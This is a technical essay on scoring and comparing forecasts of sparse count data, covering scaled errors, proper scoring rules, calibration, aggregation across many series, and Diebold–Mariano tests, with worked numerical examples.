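Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed scaled errors as the standard. They tried many metrics on three ordinary series, including monthly lubricant sales with some zeros, and only MASE avoided infinite or undefined values on all three. Hyndman (2006), in *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*, recommended MASE for intermittent series. MASE avoids division by zero in most cases, but it still favours forecasting 0 when most values are zero. RMSSE keeps the scaling but favours forecasting the mean, so it is better for sparse counts if the user needs the expected number.

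Davydenko and Fildes object that MASE is vulnerable to small denominators and that averaging it over series favours the benchmark. They prefer the geometric mean, across series, of the ratio of a model's MAE to the benchmark's. They tested this on a manufacturer's monthly demand forecasts, which its staff had often adjusted by hand. The adjustments raised MAPE from 48% to 57%, but lowered the median percentage error from 25% to 20% and improved their measure by 10%. Their measure handles zero outcomes, but it uses absolute errors, so it would still favour forecasting 0 on a series of mostly zeros. They allow analysts to use squared errors in the ratio instead.

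Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, make the more radical proposal of comparing forecasts with the mean of the process that generates the demand instead of with outcomes. They tested always forecasting 0, exponential smoothing, and Croston's method, which separately smooths the size of the non-zero demands and the gaps between them. In simulations where demand occurred in a fifth of periods and was almost always one unit, MAE was 0.20 for forecasting 0 and about 0.32 for the other two. Measured against the true mean, the average absolute error was 0.03 for Croston's method, 0.07 for smoothing and 0.20 for forecasting 0.

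Their case against existing metrics assumes that Croston's method is better than smoothing and that smoothing is better than forecasting 0. They reject any metric that ranks the three differently. Squared error produced the assumed ranking when demand was independent from one period to the next. It failed their test when demand came in streaks, where each period had a 70% chance of repeating the previous period's demand of 0 or 1. Smoothing then had a mean squared error of 0.245, against 0.264 for Croston's method.

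But squared error seems to be right in that simulation, because smoothing reacts to the streaks and Croston's method largely ignores them. The best possible one-step forecast is 0.7 after a period with demand and 0.3 after one without, which gives a mean squared error of 0.21. Prestwich and colleagues score forecasts against the long-run mean of 0.5, so this forecast would have a mean-based squared error of 0.04, worse than both smoothing (0.028) and Croston's method (0.013). Their measure can therefore penalise a model for using real information about the next period. On real data, the analyst also has to estimate the mean, and Prestwich and colleagues suggest, as one method, a moving average that includes later values.

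Cost-based measures score a forecast by the cost of the decisions it leads to. Suppose the branch office pays 1 unit for each idle on-call person and 5 units for each unhandled incident. If each person can handle one incident a week, the expected weekly cost is 3.00 with nobody on call, 1.29 with one person and 1.56 with two. The forecast with the lowest MAE would leave nobody on call, which is the most expensive of these choices. If an unhandled incident costs 10 units, two people become the cheapest choice. This kind of measure is the most relevant to the office, but the forecaster it ranks first may not be the best for someone with different costs.

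*Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness for stock control. On one company's orders, a weighted moving average had the lowest MASE, 0.80, followed by two versions of the pretrained forecaster Chronos-Bolt at about 0.89. Methods designed for intermittent demand came last. The methods with low MASE tended to forecast total demand about right or too low, while the specialised methods forecast too much during periods without demand. A business that loses more from empty shelves than surplus stock might still prefer forecasts that are too high. When the paper ranked 38 methods within each of 31 demand patterns, no class of methods was best for every pattern.

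Hewamalage and colleagues hold that no single metric suits every series, and *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a survey of the main metrics, concluded the same. The survey still recommended sMAPE and mean squared error for reporting results, but sMAPE is one of the worst choices for sparse counts. Knowing what the forecast is for narrows the choice of metric. A finance team that adds up expected incidents over 200 offices needs means, because the sum of the means is the mean of the total, whereas the sum of 200 medians of 0 is still 0. A manager planning on-call staff needs a higher number that depends on the costs. A model that predicts the whole distribution can supply both.

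## Scoring predicted distributions of counts

A predicted distribution is only useful if its probabilities are roughly right. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the monthly number of self-driving car incidents in a database of media-reported AI failures. The series covers 128 months, of which 57% have no incidents and none has more than 4. An ARIMA model forecast 0.8 incidents for every month of the following year, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. Abraham and colleagues call the negative values "a modeling artifact" and recommend count models for statements about probability.

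The forecast also gives too little probability to high counts. An interval this wide implies a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.87, which puts 18% of its probability below zero. Rounded to whole numbers, the curve leaves only about 0.1% for months with four or more incidents. A Poisson distribution with the same mean gives those months 0.9%, and the last month of data had four incidents after an adjustment for late reports. The interval is less misleading than it looks, because it contains 0, 1 and 2, which together have a probability of 95% under the Poisson. Squared error gives both forecasts the same score, since both have a mean of 0.8.

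### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Of the weeks with a forecast 20% chance of four or more incidents, about 20% should have four or more. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so a forecaster can be very sharp and completely wrong.

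Suppose half of a department's weeks are quiet, with a Poisson mean of 1, and half are busy, with a mean of 3. The software release calendar shows which weeks are which. One forecaster checks the calendar and predicts the right Poisson distribution each week. Another ignores it and always predicts an equal mixture of the two distributions. Both are calibrated, but the forecasts based on the calendar are sharper and more useful for planning.

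### Three scores for a predicted count

A scoring rule turns a predicted distribution and an outcome into one number, and for all the rules below a lower number is better. If the outcome Y really has distribution Q, a rule S is proper when

expected S(Q, Y) ≤ expected S(P, Y) for every other forecast P

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimizes the expected score. Under a proper rule, forecasters therefore can't improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

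Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, assembled a set of tools for counts that includes proper scoring rules. Write p(y) for the forecast probability of exactly y incidents and P(k) for the forecast probability of at most k. The logarithmic score is

log score = −ln p(y)

and the ranked probability score is

RPS = sum over k = 0, 1, 2, … of (P(k) − 1 if y ≤ k, or P(k) − 0 if y > k)²

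The quantile score applies to a single quantile q of the forecast, such as the number that the count should stay at or below 99% of the time. For level τ,

quantile score = 2(1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q, and 2τ(y − q) otherwise

At the 99% level, each incident by which the observed count exceeds the quantile adds 99 times as much to the score as each incident by which it falls short. The ranked probability score (RPS) is the average of the quantile scores over all levels.

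The log score uses only the forecast probability of the count that occurred. It is the only proper score with this property when there are more than two possible outcomes. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest in forecasting deaths from armed conflict, gives this result from 1969 as a reason for using the log score. In the example of quiet and busy weeks, the long-run average log score is 1.62 for the forecaster who checks the calendar and 1.83 for the one who doesn't, so the score rewards sharpness as well as calibration.

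If a forecast gives the observed count no probability at all, the log score is infinite. The organisers of FluSight, a US influenza forecasting contest, capped the penalty at a fixed value, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that this makes the score improper. The problem is common with models that output random samples instead of probabilities. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) warns that the score is infinite if the observed count never appears among the samples. With 1,000 samples from a Poisson distribution with mean 2, there is a 42% chance that none equals 8. Grouping the counts into bins helps, but the VIEWS organisers acknowledge that this also makes the score improper.

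The RPS stays finite in such cases because probability near the outcome also improves the score. It is measured in incidents, and it equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one number.

### Two distributions with a mean of 2

Suppose one model predicts a Poisson distribution with mean 2 every week, and another predicts a negative binomial with mean 2 and variance 6. Huynh (2024), in *Weighted-Average Least Squares for Negative Binomial Regression*, writes the negative binomial's variance as μ + μ²/ρ, where μ is the mean. Here ρ must be 1, so the second model gives y incidents a probability of 1/3 × (2/3)ʸ.

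| Incidents | Probability, Poisson | Probability, neg. binomial | Log score, Poisson | Log score, neg. binomial | RPS, Poisson | RPS, neg. binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 33.3% | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 14.8% | 1.31 | 1.91 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 6.6% | 2.41 | 2.72 | 1.38 | 1.59 |
| 8 | 0.09% | 1.3% | 7.06 | 4.34 | 5.23 | 4.96 |

If the negative binomial is the true distribution, its log score averages 1.91 in the long run, against 2.27 for the Poisson. But the Poisson has the better log score in every week with one to four incidents, and a short window may consist mostly of such weeks. For example, suppose a thirteen-week window has three weeks with no incidents, three with one, three with two, two with three and two with four. The average log score is then 1.70 for the Poisson and 1.82 for the negative binomial, so the wrong model scores better.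 If one of the weeks with two incidents had eight instead, the ranking would reverse, with averages of 2.14 for the Poisson and 2.00 for the negative binomial.

The misleading windows have no very busy weeks and few empty ones. Empty weeks also favour the negative binomial, so a quiet window doesn't always mislead. The Poisson gets the better log score in about 12% of all thirteen-week windows.

The 99% quantile score is much less reliable. The Poisson's 99% quantile is 6 and the negative binomial's is 11, so the Poisson scores better whenever no week has more than 6 incidents. That happens in 46% of thirteen-week windows, although the Poisson's long-run average score is nearly twice as bad, 0.43 against 0.23.

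The scores also differ in how much weight they give to a rare event. On the log score, the negative binomial's advantage in one week with eight incidents makes up for its losses in four and a half weeks with two incidents each. On the RPS, it makes up for its loss in only one such week. An analyst who cares about outages would learn more from the log score or a high quantile, but the quantile would require a longer window.

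On some series, the Poisson and negative binomial distributions fit almost equally well. A model's log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit for count regressions, is its total log score with the sign reversed. For the self-driving car incidents, Abraham and colleagues report a log-likelihood of −132.49 for a Poisson regression and −132.39 for a negative binomial one. The difference is only 0.1 over the 128 months used to fit the models. The variance of the series, 0.75, is only slightly above its mean of 0.62, so the Poisson would be adequate.

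Scoring only the busy weeks, to make up for their shortage, misleads in the opposite direction because it rewards forecasters who always predict high values. Lerch and colleagues simulated a perfect forecaster and an "extremist" whose forecasts were always 2.5 units higher. Over all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean absolute error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.16 against 1.35. Selecting cases by outcome causes the same problem when the forecasts are full distributions. Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring every case with a proper scoring rule that gives more weight to the extreme part of the distribution.

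### A calibration histogram for counts

A single score can't show what is wrong with a forecast. For continuous data, analysts often check calibration by computing the forecast probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. For counts, the histogram isn't flat even if the forecasts are perfect, because the cumulative probability rises in jumps. Under a Poisson forecast with mean 2, for example, it is never below 0.135, the probability of a zero.

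*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a fix that picks a random point within the jump at the observed count, between P(y − 1) and P(y), so the histogram changes slightly with each run. Czado and colleagues proposed a non-random version that spreads each observation evenly across its jump. For example, a week with no incidents adds equally to every part of the histogram between 0 and 0.135.

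If the analyst uses the Poisson forecast on data from the negative binomial, the lowest tenth of the histogram contains 25% of the observations and the highest tenth 17%, while the tenths near the middle each contain 5% to 6%. This U shape means the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope usually means they are too high or too low.

Thirteen weeks are too few for such a histogram, since each tenth would contain only 1.3 observations on average. A flat histogram also doesn't prove that a forecast is good, because the forecaster who ignored the release calendar would produce one too.

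A simpler check, the marginal calibration diagram, compares the average forecast probability of each count with how often that count occurred. For the self-driving car series, a Poisson distribution with the observed mean of 0.62 predicts a count of zero in 54% of months, close to the actual 57%.

### Averaging over many series

One reason to combine results from many series is that a single short window provides little evidence about rare events. The usual methods are to average the scores after scaling them to a common size, or to rank the models on each series and average the ranks. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) show in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* that the two methods can lead to different choices of model, and that averaging ranks can lead to the wrong choice no matter how many series are used.

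The simulation drew 100,000 test sets from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One model forecast that distribution exactly, and the other forecast a bell curve that was too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.85. The table shows the results on the 99% quantile score, where a mean rank of 1 would mean that a model had the best score on every series.

| Test points per series | Mean rank, true model | Mean rank, narrow model | Mean score, true model | Mean score, narrow model |
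|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 28 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 1.37 | 1.63 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The true 99% quantile is 2.33, while the narrow model's is 1.98. In 91% of the sets with four points, every point is below 1.98, and the narrow model wins by a little because its quantile is closer to the data. It loses by a lot in most of the other sets, but ranking gives a large loss the same weight as a small win. With two models, the one that wins more often gets the better mean rank, whereas a proper score favors the true distribution only when the scores themselves are averaged.

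The same thing happens with counts. If 200 offices all follow the negative binomial above and the analyst tests each for four weeks, the Poisson will have the better 99% quantile score at about 79% of them. Testing more offices would only estimate that percentage more precisely. Longer windows would help, and from twelve weeks onwards the negative binomial has the better score at most offices.

Ranks are safer with scores that depend less on rare events. On the continuous version of the RPS, the true model had the better mean rank even with four points, 1.45 against 1.55 for the narrow model. On the 99% quantile score, median scores also chose the narrow model, with both 4 and 28 points. Averaging the ratio of the two models' scores made the narrow model look 7% better on that score with four points, and 0.5% better even on the continuous RPS. Corani and colleagues list the win rate among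 the unreliable summaries too, and the fev-bench comparison of pretrained forecasters uses it.

Corani and colleagues then compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on three collections of sparse demand series. On the RPS, ranks and mean scores agreed within each collection. At high quantiles they did not:

| Collection | Series | Longest test set | Mean rank chose, 97.5% quantile | Mean rank chose, 99.5% quantile | Mean scaled score chose, both quantiles |
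|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | 30,490 daily | 28 days | Poisson in short tests, negative binomial in long ones | Poisson | negative binomial |
| Auto | 3,000 monthly | 6 months | Poisson | Poisson | negative binomial |
| RAF | 5,000 monthly | 12 months | Poisson | Poisson | negative binomial |

With real data nobody knows the true distribution, so these results can't prove that the mean score was right. Corani and colleagues treat the negative binomial as the correct choice at high quantiles because earlier research supports it for sparse demand and because its mean rank kept improving as the test sets grew. On M5, the rank eventually switched in its favor at the 97.5% level. They assume the same would happen at the 99.5% level with more data, which is plausible but untested. At the 75% and 83.5% levels on M5, however, the Poisson won by every criterion, so a shop that aims to meet demand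 on four days out of five might do better with it.

Ranks are attractive mainly because they need no scaling factor, and the usual factors, such as the one in MASE, behave badly on sparse series. Corani and colleagues tried three scaling factors: the naive forecast's error, the mean of the training data, and the score of the training data's distribution. The same model had the best mean score with all three, but they still advise checking any result with at least two of them.

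Ranks also limit the effect of outliers. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found that erroneous forecasts had an excessive influence on average scores, although they made up fewer than 0.2% of each model's total. Corani and colleagues argue, however, that rare large losses are the evidence about high quantiles, and that ranking discards most of it. This is convincing for genuine outcomes but not for recording errors, which an analyst should correct by a rule set before looking at the scores. Badly wrong forecasts differ from recording errors because a user would have received them. Bosse and colleagues removed such forecasts to illustrate a point about scoring, but say that an ordinary evaluation should usually keep them.

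Averaging does not show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Corani and colleagues note that with tens of thousands of series, even tiny differences tend to be significant under the Diebold–Mariano test, and tests based on mean ranks have the same weakness as the ranks themselves.

### Scoring counts on a log scale

Even when series share the same units, it isn't obvious how much weight each should get. The expected RPS of a perfect Poisson forecast is about 5.6 when the mean is 100 and 1.1 when it is 4, so series and periods with high counts dominate an average. Bosse and colleagues propose taking logarithms of both the forecasts and the outcomes before scoring, at least as a supplement to the usual scores. The score then measures relative error, so a forecast of 200 when the outcome is 100 is about as bad as a forecast of 2,000 when the outcome is 1,000.

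Their main argument concerns epidemics, which tend to grow exponentially. Suppose two forecasters both misjudge the weekly growth rate by 0.2, one too low and one too high. After two weeks, the low forecast's absolute error is only 67% of the high forecast's, but on the log scale their absolute errors are equal.

Bosse and colleagues tested the idea on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022, using an approximation to the continuous RPS. The log scale penalized models less for overshooting after a peak and more for missing the start of a new wave. The order of the seven models mostly stayed the same for a single forecast but changed noticeably on average scores, though the combined forecast of the participating teams remained first. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* argues that places with many cases should count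 for more, while an official watching for new outbreaks may prefer the log scale, so neither order is the correct one.

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues first add 1 to every value. They show that the choice of constant affects how much influence each location has. With 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest locations had the most influence. They also warn that forecasts that give substantial probability to zero can score very badly on the log scale.

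For sparse counts, taking logs before scoring can defeat the purpose of comparing distributions. If we add 1 and take logs in the example with a mean of 2, the Poisson's RPS in a week with eight incidents is 0.94 and the negative binomial's is 0.98, so the model that gave eight incidents almost no probability now scores better. The Poisson scores better for every count except zero. The transformed score is still proper, so the negative binomial has the better average score in the long run if it is the true distribution, but only because of the weeks with no incidents. For Poisson counts with larger means, the square root works better than the logarithm because it makes the expected score of a perfect forecast nearly the same whatever the mean.

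Taking the logarithm of the scores, rather than of the counts before scoring, produces an improper score that rewards overconfidence. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues where the true spread was 1, this made a forecast with a spread of 0.9 look best. The log score doesn't require choosing a scale, because expressing the counts as logs or square roots leaves the difference between two forecasters' scores unchanged.

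## Testing whether two forecasters differ

The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, is the usual way to check whether a difference in average scores is larger than chance would produce.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Write dₜ for the loss difference in week t and d̄ for its mean over n weeks. The null hypothesis is that neither forecaster has an expected advantage:

E(dₜ) = 0 for every week t

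The loss can be an absolute error, a squared error or a score for a predicted distribution. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the two models' errors may be correlated with each other.

To judge whether d̄ is far from zero, the analyst needs its variance. Let γₖ be the covariance between loss differences k weeks apart, so that γ₀ is the ordinary variance. In a long window, the variance of d̄ is close to ω²/n, where

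ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

is called the long-run variance. It allows for autocorrelation in the same way as the effective sample size does. Dividing the mean by its estimated standard error gives the statistic:

DM = d̄ / √(estimated ω² / n)

If the null hypothesis is true and the window is long, the test statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 in about 5% of windows. This result requires the loss difference to have the same mean, variance and autocovariances throughout the window, and its autocorrelations to die out fairly quickly.

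Suppose the IT department compares exponential smoothing with a network over 52 weeks. The loss difference, smoothing's squared error minus the network's, has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4. If the weeks are independent, the standard error is 4/√52 = 0.55 and the statistic is 2.16, which is significant at the 5% level. With first-order autocorrelation of 0.4, the long-run variance ω² is 16 × 1.4/0.6 = 37.3 instead of 16. The standard error rises to 0.85 and the statistic drops to 1.42, with a p-value of about 0.16.

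An analyst who follows Diebold and Mariano's original advice would report 2.16 in both cases. They suggested including covariances only up to γₕ₋₁ for forecasts h steps ahead, because the errors of an optimal forecast are uncorrelated beyond lag h − 1. At one step ahead, this leaves only γ₀. But the forecasters compared are often not optimal. The naive forecast, for example, makes autocorrelated errors whenever a series keeps moving in one direction.

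Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, tested US unemployment forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters against the naive forecast over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. For the current quarter's unemployment rate, the original statistic was 2.83 in favour of the professionals. The loss differences had a first-order autocorrelation of 0.67, mainly because of the naive forecast's errors. Including the first few covariances in the estimate of ω² reduced the statistic to 1.81, which is not significant at the 5% level.

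### A correction for small samples

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two changes in 1997 that are now routine. They compare the statistic with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and first multiply it by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

The factor, which depends only on the number of forecasts and the horizon, makes up for a bias in the estimate of ω². This estimate tends to be too small in short windows because it measures variation around the window's own mean.

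For 52 forecasts made one step ahead, the correction factor is √(51/52) = 0.99, and the 5% threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.01. The department's statistic falls from 2.16 to 2.14 and is still significant, so the correction does not fix the analyst's omission of autocorrelation. For 24 monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor is √(6.5/24) = 0.52, which reduces a statistic of 3 to 1.56, well below the threshold of 2.07.

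At long horizons, the estimate of ω² can be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often this happens. For forecasts six steps ahead, the estimate was negative in roughly 12% to 22% of simulations with 16 forecasts and in about 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the result of a two-sided test automatically significant. With eight forecasts, this produced false positives in up to 47% of simulations, compared with an intended rate of 10%. Treating a negative estimate as a non-significant result kept the rate at or below about 16%, but made real differences harder to detect.

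### False positives and power

Even when the estimate of ω² is positive, the test produces too many false positives in short windows, because the normal distribution ignores the estimate's uncertainty. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, measured this using pairs of equally accurate forecasters whose errors were correlated over one to five periods, as errors in forecasts two to six steps ahead would be. The table shows how often a 5% test found a difference.

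| Errors correlated over | Original test, 40 forecasts | Fixed-smoothing, 40 forecasts | Original test, 120 forecasts | Fixed-smoothing, 120 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 7.7% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 3 periods | 12.4% | 4.1% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 periods | 19.6% | 4.3% | 8.6% | 4.9% |

Fixed-smoothing methods keep the same kind of statistic but use thresholds that allow for a noisy estimate of ω². One version gives less weight to covariances at longer lags, reaching zero at lag M, and raises the threshold according to b = M/n. For a two-sided 5% test, the threshold is

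1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting M to √n, rounded down. For the department's 52 weeks, M is 7, b is 0.135 and the threshold is 2.37. If the sample autocorrelations were exactly 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, the statistic would be 1.52. Because the weights shrink the covariances, this is slightly higher than 1.42, but it is further below its threshold.

The version in the table splits the loss differences into waves that complete one cycle over the window, two cycles, and so on. The analyst estimates ω² from the strength of the m slowest waves. Each wave provides two pieces of information, so the statistic follows a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. If m is the cube root of n, rounded down, 52 weeks give six degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.45, while 13 weeks give four degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.78. Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo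 (2024), in *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples*, found that fixed-smoothing tests also keep false positives near the intended rate when the forecasts are probability distributions.

The higher thresholds somewhat reduce power, the chance of detecting a real difference. With 16 one-step forecasts, Harvey and colleagues simulated two forecasters, one with seven times the mean squared error of the other. The corrected Diebold–Mariano test detected the difference in 82% of simulations at the 10% level, and the fixed-smoothing test in 66%. With 64 forecasts, the corrected test detected a twofold difference in 70% of simulations. These differences are much larger than in most comparisons between neural and classical models, where the leading models often differ by a few per cent. However, the simulated pairs lacked the shared errors that make a difference easier to detect.

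Harvey and colleagues recommend the corrected test for one-step forecasts and fixed smoothing for longer horizons. But their main one-step simulations had no autocorrelation, a condition the unemployment forecasts did not meet. In Coroneo and Iacone's later simulations, the original one-step test had a false positive rate of 13% with 120 forecasts when the underlying errors had an autocorrelation of 0.8. The rate stayed close to 5% with fixed smoothing and with a bootstrap that resampled blocks of neighbouring periods. Fixed smoothing is therefore the safer default for weekly counts, even one step ahead, because a bad release can affect several weeks.

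### When the advantage changes during the window

Fixed smoothing doesn't help when the average loss difference changes over time. Suppose the network's average advantage is 3.2 in the first 26 weeks and −0.8 in the last 26, with independent noise around those levels. The overall mean is still 1.2, and if the noise has a variance of 12, the standard deviation is still 4. Only the noise makes the mean uncertain, so the correct standard error is √(12/52) = 0.48 and the statistic should be 2.50. An estimate that assumes a constant mean treats the shift as autocorrelation. With M = 7, it gives a statistic of about 1.4, almost the same as in the example with real autocorrelation.

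Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, prove that when the mean changes over time, the standard test's false-positive rate falls towards zero as the sample grows, and that its power can fall too. To correct this, they estimate ω² from deviations around a local average instead of the overall mean. They also change the null hypothesis to equal average accuracy over the window, which allows each forecaster to be ahead for part of it.

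In the example, their version would support the claim that the network had the lower expected loss over those 52 weeks, but not a claim about next year. They state that two forecasters can be equally accurate over one period but not another. A department that expects more shifts of this kind should include them in the uncertainty, so the smaller standard error is right only for a claim about the past.

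### Forecasts, models and methods

So far, the test has compared forecasts without regard to how they were produced. Diebold intended it only for this use and prefers full-sample methods for comparing models. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) reply that the test would have had limited success if it applied only to judgmental forecasts such as surveys, because such data are scarce. That explains why researchers apply the test to models, but whether the result is valid depends on the hypothesis they want to test.

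One possible hypothesis is that two models would forecast equally well if their parameters were estimated from unlimited data. In practice the data are limited, and errors in the estimated parameters add uncertainty that the Diebold–Mariano statistic may miss. West showed in 1996 that in some cases this uncertainty doesn't matter in large samples. According to Coroneo and Iacone's summary, these cases include when the estimation sample is large relative to the test window, and when a model is estimated and evaluated with the same loss, such as a least-squares regression judged on squared error.

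Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse checked this in small samples with two competing linear regressions, each using a different predictor. Estimating the coefficients from only 40 or 80 observations hardly changed the false-positive rates. This is reassuring for simple regressions, but it can't be extended to a network trained on one loss and tested on another.

The theory changes when the models are nested, meaning that one is a special case of the other. For example, a regression on last week's count is nested in a regression on last week's count and the number of software releases. If releases are irrelevant, their ideal coefficient is zero and the two ideal models make identical forecasts. The loss difference is then zero every week and has zero variance, so the usual argument that the test statistic is normally distributed fails. Clark and McCracken derived the distributions that apply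 instead.

The actual forecasts still differ, because the larger model estimates a coefficient that should be zero. With 91 weeks of training data, this raises its expected squared error by about 1/91, or 1.1%. The larger model therefore tends to forecast less accurately when the extra predictor is useless, and the ordinary test rarely gives a false positive in its favour. According to a reply in Estima's software forum thread *DMARIANO*, a significant result in favour of the larger model at short horizons is a good sign that it is more accurate. A non-significant result is much harder to interpret, since a relevant predictor may not improve the forecasts enough to offset the error added by estimating its coefficient.

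Sometimes the analyst doesn't know whether two models are distinct or would coincide at their ideal parameters. In *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024) add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold–Mariano ratio, so the analyst can compare the models without first testing whether they overlap.

Giacomini and White test instead whether two forecasting methods have the same expected loss with the parameters they actually estimate. They assume each method has a limited memory, for example because the analyst always refits it on the latest 91 weeks. Estimation error then persists however long the evaluation lasts, and it counts as part of the method's performance. Under this assumption, the ordinary Diebold–Mariano statistic is valid even for nested models. An expanding window doesn't fit this framework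 because its memory keeps growing.

In the regression with software releases, Clark and McCracken's null hypothesis is that releases are irrelevant, while Giacomini and White's is that adding them brings no gain in accuracy with 91 weeks of data. The second hypothesis holds when the releases explain extra variation equal to about 1.1% of the noise variance, just enough to offset the error added by estimating their coefficient. An economist who wants to know whether one variable helps predict another needs to test the first hypothesis, and a department choosing software needs to test the second.

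For neural networks, the method hypothesis is usually the only practical one to test. A network's ideal parameters are of little interest in themselves, and nobody has a workable formula for how errors in thousands of trained weights affect the loss difference. But if the analyst trains the network just once, the test can support only the fitted-model claim, because one run can't show how much the results depend on the seed.

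Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test, which looks for information available today that predicts which method will do better next. The null hypothesis becomes

E(dₜ₊₁ | information available in week t) = 0

The analyst chooses a few known quantities, such as this week's loss difference, and tests whether they predict next week's difference. In the department's example, the autocorrelation of 0.4 is nearly three standard errors from zero, so this week's difference does help predict next week's. The predicted difference is 1.2 + 0.4 × (this week's difference − 1.2), which is negative whenever this week's difference is below −1.8. The department could normally use the network and switch to smoothing after such weeks. The conditional test can therefore be useful even if the average advantage isn't significant, though the department would have to check the switching rule on later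 data.

### A t-test across a dozen regions

In many small studies, researchers fit the same models to several related series, such as one for each of twelve regions of a country. They calculate each model's average error in each region and run a paired t-test on the twelve differences. This looks like a Diebold–Mariano test with regions in place of weeks, but it tests a different hypothesis.

The t-test treats the regions as a random sample from a larger population of regions. A significant result means the average advantage would probably extend to other regions in the same period. The test can't show whether the advantage would persist in another period, because all twelve differences come from the same one. If the twelve regions make up the whole country, there may be no larger population to generalise to.

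Treating the result as evidence about future performance overstates the certainty when the regions share shocks. Suppose that, over repeated test periods, the regions' average loss differences have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, so a heatwave that favours one model in one region tends to favour it in the others. The variance of the twelve-region mean is then 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3 times what it would be for independent regions. The t-test doesn't account for this, because it estimates the variance from the spread between regions, and a shock that moves all regions together doesn't increase that spread. On average, this estimate is only 0.7 times the true variance of a single region's average loss difference. The true standard error is therefore √(4.3/0.7), or about 2.5, times the one in the t-test.

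| Correlation between regions | False positives in a 5% t-test with 12 regions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 39% |

To support a claim about future periods, the analyst can average the loss difference across the twelve regions for each week and apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting series. A shock that hits every region then enters the test as one large weekly value rather than twelve. The conclusion, however, applies only to these twelve regions. The t-test is reasonable if the regions' results are close to independent, for example because each region has its own model and their test periods lie in different years.

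### Rare misses and tail forecasts

Forecasts of rare events cause a problem that neither more frequent data nor a better estimate of ω² will solve. Analysts often judge a prediction interval by the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval.

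Suppose one model always forecasts 0 to 8 incidents and another always forecasts 0 to 10. At most 8 incidents occur in 95% of weeks, and exactly 9 occur in the other 5%. The narrow interval scores 8 in an ordinary week and 48 in a week with 9 incidents, while the wide one always scores 10. Both average 10 in the long run. But 51% of thirteen-week windows contain no week with 9 incidents. In those windows, the narrow interval beats the wide one by 2 every week, so the estimated variance of the score difference is zero and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite. This still happens in 7% of 52-week windows.

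Coelho's *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that the same thing happens with intervals in general and with extreme quantiles. If the outcome falls inside both intervals, the score difference equals the difference in width, which the analyst knew in advance. Only the misses add information, so the number of misses acts as the sample size. Coelho proves that, for some pairs of forecasts, every test needs a certain number of misses, however rare they are. A comparison of 99% intervals can therefore need about twenty times as many forecasts as one of 80% intervals.

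In simulations with 250 forecasts and equally good 99% intervals, the Diebold–Mariano test wrongly favoured the narrower interval in 12% of cases with normally distributed outcomes and 19% with heavier tails. The intended rate in each direction was 2.5%, and the test never wrongly favoured the wider interval in more than 2.8% of cases. It wrongly favoured the narrower interval at more than twice the intended rate whenever the expected number of misses (outcomes outside the interval) was below 25. At the nominal miss rate of 5%, weekly forecasts with 95% intervals would take almost ten years to produce 25 misses.

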